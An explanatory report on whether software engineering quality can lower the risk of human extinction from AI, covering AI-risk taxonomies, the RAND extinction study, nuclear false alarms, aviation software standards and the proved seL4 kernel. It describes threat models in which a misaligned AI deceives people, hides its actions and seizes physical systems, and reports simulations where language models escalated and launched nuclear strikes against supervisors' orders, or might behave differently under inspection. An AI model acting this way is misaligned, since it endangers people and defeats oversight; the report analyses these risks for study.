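# Can software quality reduce the risk of human extinction from advanced AI?

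## What is software quality, and how could AI lead to extinction?

Software quality is the degree to which a program meets its stated requirements and the real needs behind them. Engineers pursue it through written specifications, careful design, testing, secure construction and, where a mistake would cost lives, mathematical proof. Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that AI systems, or people using them, cause the death of every human. At least one researcher at a leading AI company puts the chance of this happening within a decade above one in ten, while other specialists doubt that the claim has enough content to assess.

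AI systems are software, and they act on the world largely through other software, so better engineering might remove some of the danger. How much depends on how extinction would happen. Careful programming can do a lot to prevent a coding error in a missile-warning computer, but less to stop a person who wants to kill everyone.

### Faults, errors and failures

The main international standard for software quality is ISO/IEC 25010, whose current edition is ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023). It divides product quality into nine characteristics, including functional suitability, reliability and security. Functional suitability covers users' implied needs as well as their stated ones, so a program can meet every term of its contract and still be of poor quality. The 2023 edition added safety, which *ISO 25010*, an online guide to the standard, describes as the degree to which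 a product avoids states that endanger life, health, property or the environment. A safe product in this sense keeps its operation within safe limits, recognises and warns of a dangerous course of events, and goes into a safe condition after a failure.

Engineers describe software problems as a chain from fault to error to failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is any part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service users receive is no longer correct. Suppose a hospital's dosing program miscalculates the age of anyone born on 29 February. The wrong line of code is the fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When such a patient arrives, the program stores a wrong age, which is the error. If a nurse notices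 that the screen gives a man of forty-four an age of eleven, no failure follows. If nobody notices, the program prints a child's dose, which is the failure.

Engineers can prevent faults, find and remove them, build systems that keep working despite them, and estimate how many remain. A vulnerability is a fault inside a system that lets something outside it, such as an intruder, do harm.

Avižienis and colleagues point out that a service can fail because it breaks its specification (the precise statement of what the system must and must not do) or because the specification itself was wrong. Verification checks the program against the specification, while validation checks the specification against what people actually need. Suppose a school orders a program to lock its doors at four every afternoon. Testing that the bolts slide at four is verification. Asking whether the chess club is still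 inside at that time is validation, and testing the bolts can't answer that question. Formal verification, the strongest kind of verification, uses a machine to check a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions. A proof that the school's program locks the doors at four would still hold if children were locked inside.

Reliability, safety and security are also distinct properties. Reliability, according to *ISO 25010*, concerns "specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time". A lift that gets stuck at the ground floor every other day is unreliable, even if nobody gets hurt. A lift that arrives on time for years but travels with its doors open is unsafe, though it may be perfectly reliable if its specification doesn't require closed doors. Security concerns what unauthorised people can learn, alter or block, so a lift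 that accepts commands from any phone in the building is insecure, even if it runs smoothly when nobody interferes. Safety matters most for extinction. Security is a close second, because an attacker looks for exactly the rare input that a tester never tried.

### Written code and trained models

A programmer can find and correct the wrong line in the dosing program, but most of the AI systems that now worry researchers learn their behaviour through training. Their developers write a training program that feeds examples or tasks to a large mathematical function, scores the output, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the function to improve the score. After a great many adjustments, the result is a trained model. Its behaviour comes from those numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

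To remove an unwanted behaviour from a model, a developer has to train it further and then check whether the behaviour has gone, because the weights contain no line stating a rule such as "decline to help with weapons" that she could edit. For most of what the model does, there is also no specification to check it against.

The weights, though, are surrounded by a great deal of code that people wrote, or could at least read line by line. This includes the training program, the servers that run the model, the controls on who may copy the weights, and the isolated computer system in which developers train or test a model. It also includes the programs that run power grids, laboratories and weapons. Established software engineering methods apply to all of this code without adjustment. The phrase "the quality of AI software" therefore covers both this code, which engineers know how to work on,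 and the weights, which they are still learning to work on.

### Three groups of routes

Press accounts usually name two broad paths to catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes them as people turning very powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. Because this report is about engineering, it also needs to cover paths in which no AI has aims of its own and nobody is malicious.

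That group is ordinary failure, in which a program inside a lethal system does the wrong thing. Warning computers have already produced false alarms of nuclear attack, and the danger would grow if armed forces let machines make more of the decision about how to respond. In the second group, a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, acts on its own and kills everyone, either because it sets out to or because people are in the way of something else. In the remaining group, the deliberate pathway, people intend extinction and use AI to cause it. Ordinary failure and misaligned AI are both accidental pathways, because no human wants the outcome.

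The split between purpose and mistake goes back at least to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and by whether that happened before or after their release. He has four causes, which gives eight classes:

| Cause | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, a tester or even a janitor sabotages the code; someone trains the system on bad data | Hackers alter a working system or help an unsafe one escape from its laboratory |
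| By mistake | Bugs in the source code, or goals that do not match human values | Undetected bugs, misunderstood commands |
| Environment | People obtain a complete system from an unknown source | A cosmic ray flips a single bit in the hardware |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops its own goals | The same, after the system has passed human ability |

One of his examples shows how similar cases in different rows can be. A hacker flips a sign in the formula that scores an AI's success, and a system built to cure cancer starts to maximise the number of cases. A tired programmer could make the same change by mistake with one keystroke and cause the same damage. A good code review might catch either change.

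Yampolskiy considers an AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can build in every other kind of flaw as well. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), keeps that ranking. The argument is sound, but it compares only how bad the cases are and how hard they are to stop. Anyone deciding where to direct effort would also need an estimate of how often each case would arise, which the argument doesn't give. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, later used Yampolskiy's taxonomy as the starting framework for its own classification by cause.

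*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that kill all or almost all humans by whether there was an intent to kill. The intent can be that of a state, another institution, a few individuals or the AI itself. A misaligned AI's decision to exterminate people therefore counts as intentional in this taxonomy, though it would be accidental in one that considers only human intentions.

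Their scenarios also don't fit neatly into the three groups. In one, rival states hard-code "red lines" into fleets of tens of millions of military drones. Each crossing triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a deeper line, until the war has killed almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman call this intentional, since the states did mean to kill some people. But no one meant to kill everyone, and the final cause is a set of rigid software rules that nobody tested against each other, so the scenario fits best under ordinary failure. In another scenario, nobody intends any killing. Robots become the main producers and consumers, solar panels replace farmland because they earn more, and people starve. Every program involved might meet its specification. If extinction came like that, software quality in the engineer's sense could have done almost nothing to prevent it, except through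 validation of the most demanding kind.

### Could AI actually do it? The RAND study

Whether any of these routes could end in extinction is partly a question of physics and biology. RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, examined this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of the entire species as extinction. They asked whether an AI could succeed and did not consider whether it would try.

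Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear states, Vermeer writes, some people would most likely survive. Humans live too far apart for direct targeting, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed off the dinosaurs, and the warheads could not irradiate all the usable farmland. The RAND team also considered how AI might cause a launch. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team looked at a government that places AI in the decision chain, false messages or falsified sensor data that deceive leaders, and unauthorised control through computer networks. The researchers thought that strict safeguards in command systems rule this out "at present". The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that they said this could change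 if governments build AI into the decision chain or if an AI gains unauthorised access.

The report found engineered disease more plausible. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100 percent, though, and AI could help spread them quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them by some other means to cause extinction. The report could not determine whether this is a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

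Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, at least at the poles. But factories can make far stronger greenhouse gases at scale, and these persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

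In all the scenarios the team found that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or launch systems;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

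Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. If that is right, denying an AI any one of them is enough, and control over physical systems depends largely on how secure their software is.

Vermeer also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He means that some actor, human or machine, would have to aim at extinction. He allows in the same article that someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities, so his finding doesn't rule out extinction caused by a misaligned AI. It does weigh heavily against ordinary failure as a direct cause, since a false launch order would be an unimaginable disaster but some people would survive it. According to the report, though, a small and battered population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so ordinary failure still contributes some of the risk.

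Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes the study, arguing that an AI that had taken control would have billions of years to finish killing everyone. The AI could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. This is a fair answer to the problem of isolated survivors, but it assumes that the AI has already gained control, and most of the obstacles RAND identified are to gaining it.

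### The dispute over plausibility

The argument reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, because he thought its work was too dangerous. His colleague Evan Hubinger then said the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years was more than 10 percent, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, told CNN that he considers it the most likely outcome.

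Other estimates vary widely. Axios lists 99.99 percent from Yampolskiy, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks such an outcome is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These figures do not all measure the same thing, because some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over it. Amodei's range, for example, is for a "catastrophic outcome". Hinton says that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

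Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the claim. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who has a doctorate in microbiology, wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes policy. He compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He also notes that blueprints for chemical weapons are public, but the weapons remain rare because laws and supply controls work. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, told the Los Angeles Times that the scenarios are science fiction that helps companies recruit.

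Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of AI development, says scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and a system much cleverer than today's could trick one of them into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares says the details hardly matter, because an AI that had improved itself far beyond human ability would find methods nobody has thought of. Even if it hated no one, people would die as a side effect if it had any goal that more computers would serve and no reason to keep the planet habitable.

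Soares's reply makes Khlaaf's complaint harder to dismiss, since nobody can check a method that nobody can imagine. But her complaint doesn't apply to every version of the claim. RAND stated a hypothesis that could be proved wrong, and one scenario came close to doing so. People can also look for the capabilities RAND lists in actual systems, before any catastrophe. The two camps may disagree less than they seem to about what current systems can do. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems are not capable of making humanity lose control. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, says in *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) that "We are very far away". Hubinger, Larsen and Soares are talking about systems that do not exist yet, and the real disagreement is over whether and how soon they will.

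People disagree more about how likely deliberate misuse of AI is to cause extinction than about whether it could. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes a study in the medical journal *The Lancet* that lists malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, though the likelihood of each "remains low".

Khlaaf, a leading sceptic, doubts that an AI could seize nuclear weapons because the facilities have no connection to the public internet and because engineers built them to a far stricter standard than ordinary software. Her argument is particularly relevant to software quality because it rests partly on good engineering. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive, which shows that isolation makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

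### Adding up the routes

Because software quality bears so differently on the different routes, a single verdict on it would mislead. A short sum keeps them apart. Let *s* be a route's share of the total risk of extinction from AI, so that the shares add up to one, and let *q* be the fraction by which better software would lower the risk on that route. The overall cut is then

*s*₁*q*₁ + *s*₂*q*₂ + *s*₃*q*₃.

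Here is the sum with numbers invented purely to show how it works:

| Route | Share of the risk | Cut from software quality | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure in a lethal system | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Misaligned AI acting on its own | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| People using AI to kill everyone | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 17% |

Halving the risk from ordinary failure contributes less here than cutting the risk from misaligned AI by a tenth, because the misaligned share is six times as large. People who disagree about how plausible each cause of extinction is will choose different shares. A reader persuaded by RAND that ordinary failure would almost never kill everyone might cut its share to 1 percent and give the rest to misaligned AI, which would lower the total reduction in risk to 13.4 percent. Someone who fears malice most might swap its 30 percent share with the 60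 percent for misaligned AI, which would give a total reduction of 20 percent.

The 17 percent reduction is relative to the initial risk. If that risk were 1 percent (another invented figure), it would fall to 0.83 percent. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes himself as far too uncertain to defend any position on the risk, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) he estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a fall of 0.17 percentage points would save about fourteen million.

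The sum assumes that the routes are separate and that work on one doesn't affect the others. In practice, a group that finds one route blocked may try another, which would make the actual reduction in risk smaller. The value of *q* could also be negative for some routes if better engineering led people to trust AI with more than they otherwise would.

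## Has faulty software ever brought the world close to catastrophe?

On three well-documented occasions, computers in nuclear warning systems displayed attacks that were not happening, and American or Soviet officers had minutes to decide whether to believe them. In 1979 test data got into a live system, in 1980 a cheap chip failed, and in 1983 a satellite's sensors probably registered sunlight as missile exhaust. None of the three alarms began with an ordinary coding bug. People judged each alarm to be false, mostly because other sensors showed no attack.

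In the American system, satellites detected the heat of a missile's rocket engine, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile. Computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, combined the data and sent warnings to other command posts, mainly Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

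Ambiguous signals were routine. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counted 78 conferences in 1979 at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. The next level, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders and was held four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The level above that, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

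### November 1979: a test on the live system

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines. The data came from a test scenario. Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that testers of new warning software meant to run the scenario on an off-line backup but ran it on the operational system. NORAD's computers then automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

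Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the warning didn't fit the other evidence, because the satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had found no missiles from submarines. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a guide to the declassified records. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level.

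Investigators never fully established the cause. Press reports said that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls those reports a distortion. The simulation was part of a software test and "inexplicably" crossed to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The State Department's *National Security Policy* records a note in which a White House official called Brown's account an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball".

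Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD then got a separate test centre at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

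### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them filler messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980, a chip in the device that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The first sign of the fault came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June the fault lasted longer. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. They are counted from the first false display, which Hart and Goldwater put at about 2:26 in the morning.

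| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends, and SAC calls off its alert a minute later |

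The officers suspected an error from the start. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different numbers. NORAD's own screens never showed the false attack because they received their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

This alarm may have nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call reporting an attack. A second call put the number of missiles at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the episode to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of that day's alarm.

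Engineers first added software to recognise the error if it came back. When NORAD ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, the 2s reappeared and the new software did not immediately identify them. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

A piece of hardware had failed, but GAO also blamed the lack of software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD's engineers added a screen showing what NORAD was sending, a different format for the filler messages, and a program that compared each outgoing message with its source data. They also introduced a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from a message's contents and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the two numbers differ, the message has been altered on the way. SAC also changed its procedure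 so that, under most conditions, the duty officer checked NORAD's warning against the sensors before alerting the bombers.

These changes made a repeat of the same failure much less likely, but other false alarms continued, as auditors told Congress in 1985 in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The evidence for the Soviet case is weaker. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) rely on the later account of the officer in charge and their own analysis of the satellite's orbit.

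Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow, where he checked satellite warnings before they went to the main warning centre. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system only that year. Its radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites might extend that to 30.

The satellites watched American missile fields at a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the natural background light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite on duty lined up. High clouds over the base probably reflected a burst of sunlight into the sensors. The system reported one launch, then four more as other clouds reflected the light.

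Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. He treated the alarm as false. If he had passed it on as real, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to strike back, as Roggeveen points out.

The fault was in the design, which did not account for this alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, so even a program that met its specification would have raised the alarm. The next year the Soviet Union apparently placed a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. Later changes to hardware and software filtered out such reflections.

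### Could computers be trusted with launch on warning?

Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles once its sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead lands, so that the missiles can't be destroyed in their silos. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, concluded in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that computers were not dependable enough for this.

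Engineers can guard against a broken part by installing a spare. Borning was more worried about errors in the design or the specification, because every copy of the program contains them. These errors tend to show up in situations that nobody anticipated, and a nuclear crisis would be full of such situations. No one can realistically rehearse a crisis in which both sides' forces are on alert and reacting to each other.

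The timing of the 1980 alarm supports him. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the Soviet Union, and the conference on 3 June lasted 32 minutes. The officers doubted the warning long before the conference ended, but a policy of firing before impact would have left them little time to determine whether it was real. Each side could also see some of what the other was doing. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Brezhnev, protested in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* that the false signal had put American forces on alert. If tensions had been higher, the Soviet Union might have responded by putting its own forces on alert.

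### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas made a stronger claim about a system that did not exist yet. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a network of sensors and weapons, many of them in space, that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on flight software for the US Navy, joined a panel advising on the computing it would need. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

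His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge that holds at ten tonnes and at twenty will also hold at fifteen, because a small change in load makes a small change in stress. Passing two tests doesn't show that a program will work for the inputs between them, because one different bit of input can send it down an entirely different path. A large program also has far more possible states than anyone could test.

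Large programs become dependable mainly through use, as people run into failures and programmers correct them. A missile shield would get no such period, because its first real use would be against a full nuclear attack that would be over in minutes. Its programmers would also have to write it without knowing what warheads, decoys and countermeasures they would face. Mathematical proof would not solve this, because the specification would depend on guesses about the enemy. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the shield, so the United States would not dare to give up its own missiles. He did not claim that the shield was certain to fail.

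Parnas's opponents had two main replies. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed to the telephone network, a huge computer-controlled system that worked very well. Parnas answered that the network had grown gradually under daily use, and that a caller who gets a wrong number can dial again. The Eastport Study Group, which advised the programme on computing, offered a better reply. It agreed that a single centrally controlled system would be too complicated, and proposed many battle stations that would work almost independently, so that engineers could test one thoroughly and infer how the whole system would perform. Parnas objected that the stations would still need to share data to tell warheads from decoys, and that engineers could not test even one station realistically.

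The Eastport design would have made the software simpler, but it would not have solved the problem of an unknown enemy. The United States never built the shield, so the prediction was never tested. A much smaller missile defence, the Patriot, failed in the way Parnas feared. Its software counted time in tenths of a second, but its computer could not store one tenth exactly. After a battery in Saudi Arabia had run for about 100 hours in February 1991, the accumulated error was a third of a second. The radar looked for an incoming missile in the wrong place, and 28 American soldiers died. The designers had not expected anyone to run a battery for so long. Corrected software arrived the next day, but a defence can improve in this way only if it fights many small battles rather than a single decisive one.

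### Clean code or a well-designed system?

Better programming would have stopped only one of the three false alarms, the one in 1980, by checking each message before it left NORAD. In 1979 the software displayed and forwarded the data it received, and the fix was to keep tests away from the live system. In 1983 the fix was to add a second viewing angle. GAO considered both American failures preventable, but thought false radar reports could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

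Software quality is broader than clean code, though, and covers much of this. Standard engineering includes separating tests from operations, checking messages from end to end, and comparing sensors that work on different physical principles. Comparing sensors did more than anything else to stop the American alarms. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies notes that the most important use of American warning satellites so far has been to show that nobody had launched anything.

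How close the alarms came to causing war is disputed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. Five years later GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In criticisms summarised by the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The second coincidence is plausible, since a Soviet training launch in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, had also led to a threat assessment conference.

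Human judgment was also a less reliable safeguard than the outcomes suggest. Petrov doubted his alarm mainly because five missiles were too few. By the same reasoning, he would have believed the American displays of 1979 and 1980, which showed hundreds or thousands. Brown worried about the opposite mistake, that officers would ignore a real alarm after enough false ones.

The RAND study's reasoning suggests that some people would have survived even if one of these alarms had led to war. But that study considered today's arsenals, and the Soviet arsenal alone reached tens of thousands of warheads at its peak (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Still, the alarms are much stronger evidence that computer systems can bring the world close to catastrophe than that they can bring it close to human extinction.

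### AI in nuclear command

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that would let a few officers in a bunker order a retaliatory strike if they lost contact with their leaders and sensors detected nuclear explosions.

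The word "informing" in the 2022 pledge matters because in all three false alarms people controlled the decision, but the information that reached them was wrong. A promise that covers only the decision leaves governments free to use AI in the warning chain. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an American strategy for linking the country's forces, which has three functions, "sense, make sense, and act", and uses AI in the second to organise incoming information. Part of the strategy brings in nuclear command and communications. In 1980, officers could check NORAD's summary against the sensors' own readings, and that check worked. If a model merges all the readings into one assessment and officers see only that, they can no longer make this check.

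Experiments give some reason for concern about the models themselves. Help Net Security describes a study in which researchers had five language models act as national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, most of them violently or, in rare cases, with nuclear weapons. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. The models in both studies are now well out of date, and a simulated war may be a poor guide to behaviour in a real command centre. Still, the results show that telling a model not to launch is a weak safeguard if it can launch.

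A government would find it hard to reassure a rival about its military AI. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. A trained model gives off no such signal. Inspectors couldn't tell from its weights whether it would escalate a conflict, and it might behave well under inspection but differently in use. Research into what happens inside models has not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts.

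Help Net Security suggests that governments agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share, and start by monitoring the computing power each country devotes to military AI. Computing power is easier to measure, but a rival would learn from it only how much computing went into a model, not how the model would respond to a false alarm.

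## How much has careful engineering reduced failures in other dangerous systems?

Careful engineering has made the software in some dangerous systems very dependable. The aviation industry adopted a demanding software standard in 1992, and by 2014 investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to a software failure. Researchers have also proved that the core of an operating system meets its specification, and professional hackers who had six weeks and the full source code could not break into a helicopter that used it. These successes mostly concern whether a program meets its specification, but many of the accidents that still happen begin with a wrong specification or a situation the designers assumed would not occur.

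### Aviation: more checking where a failure would kill

Regulators in America and Europe rely largely on a document called DO-178C to approve aircraft software. It covers requirements, design, coding, testing and record-keeping, and demands more work when a failure could do more harm. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. At the more serious levels, someone other than the author has to do more of the checking.

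The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards to slow the plane after landing, may open only if the left wheels and the right wheels are both carrying weight. At Level C, the tests only have to run the line of code that checks this condition. At Level B, they have to make the condition come out both true and false, which takes just two tests, one with weight on both sides and one with weight on neither. At Level A, they also have to show that each side affects the result by itself, so the tester adds a test with weight on the left wheels alone and another with weight on the right wheels alone. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", both Level B tests would still pass, but the extra Level A tests would expose the mistake.

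*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reviewed the record of software built to the previous edition of the standard, from 1992. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and no accident that destroyed an airliner carrying passengers had been attributed to software failure. Daniels, who works in the industry, found this comforting but surprising, because nobody had published evidence of why the standard worked.

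An accident in Warsaw in 1993 shows why the wording matters. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in rain and wind on its right wheels, and its left wheels did not take the aircraft's weight for another nine seconds. The reversers stayed shut until then because the A320 had a rule much like the one above. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and burned, and two people died. The software would have passed a Level A test of a landing on the right wheels alone, because its requirements specified that the reversers stay shut. In most of the computer-related airliner incidents in a collection that Daniels cites, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in a situation that nobody had foreseen.

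The record is good evidence that aviation engineers write code that meets its requirements, and weaker evidence that the requirements are safe. It also doesn't show how much the standard contributed. An analysis of military transport software found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. Long experience, cautious design and the actions of pilots may explain part of the record. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 and the aircraft pitched violently, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels proposed having separate teams check the same program to different levels and count the defects they found. He wanted this comparison because a company trying to save money might otherwise drop the one step that mattered.

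### What a proof covers

A test shows what a program does with one input, while a proof can cover every input. For example, a function might receive readings from two sensors and return the larger one. Its specification requires the result to be at least as large as both readings and equal to one of them. If the first reading is larger or the two are equal, the function returns the first. Otherwise the second is larger, and the function returns that. The result meets both requirements in each case, and the two cases cover every possible pair of readings. If each reading is a 32-bit number, there are about 18 quintillion pairs, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need 585 years to test them all.

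Without the second clause of the specification, a function that always returned the largest number the computer can store would pass. The proof assumes that the processor works and that the compiler correctly translates the code into machine instructions. If one sensor sticks at a high value, the function will return that false reading every time and still meet its specification.

### A proved kernel and a proved compiler

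The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. If their assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and a program running on it can't subvert it with a malicious request.

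The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the proved part at 7,500 lines and the proof at 200,000. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and research. At 1,760 working hours a year, those 11 person-years come to roughly two and a half hours for each proved line.

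With that effort, Klein and colleagues found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 found earlier through student projects and work on a second version. The kernel was young, and years of ordinary use would surely have revealed more. But many of the 144 were typing errors or misread specifications that one would expect tests to catch, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened it to attack. For example, the hardware used the number 255 to signal "no interrupt", but one line of code checked for zero.

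The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take eight person-years in total, about twice the effort of an ordinary one. Later changes can also take a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5 percent of the code, but redoing the proof took about a person-year because the feature broke properties that other parts of the proof relied on. AI systems that write proofs may reduce this effort.

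The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the machine instructions that the compiler produces. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

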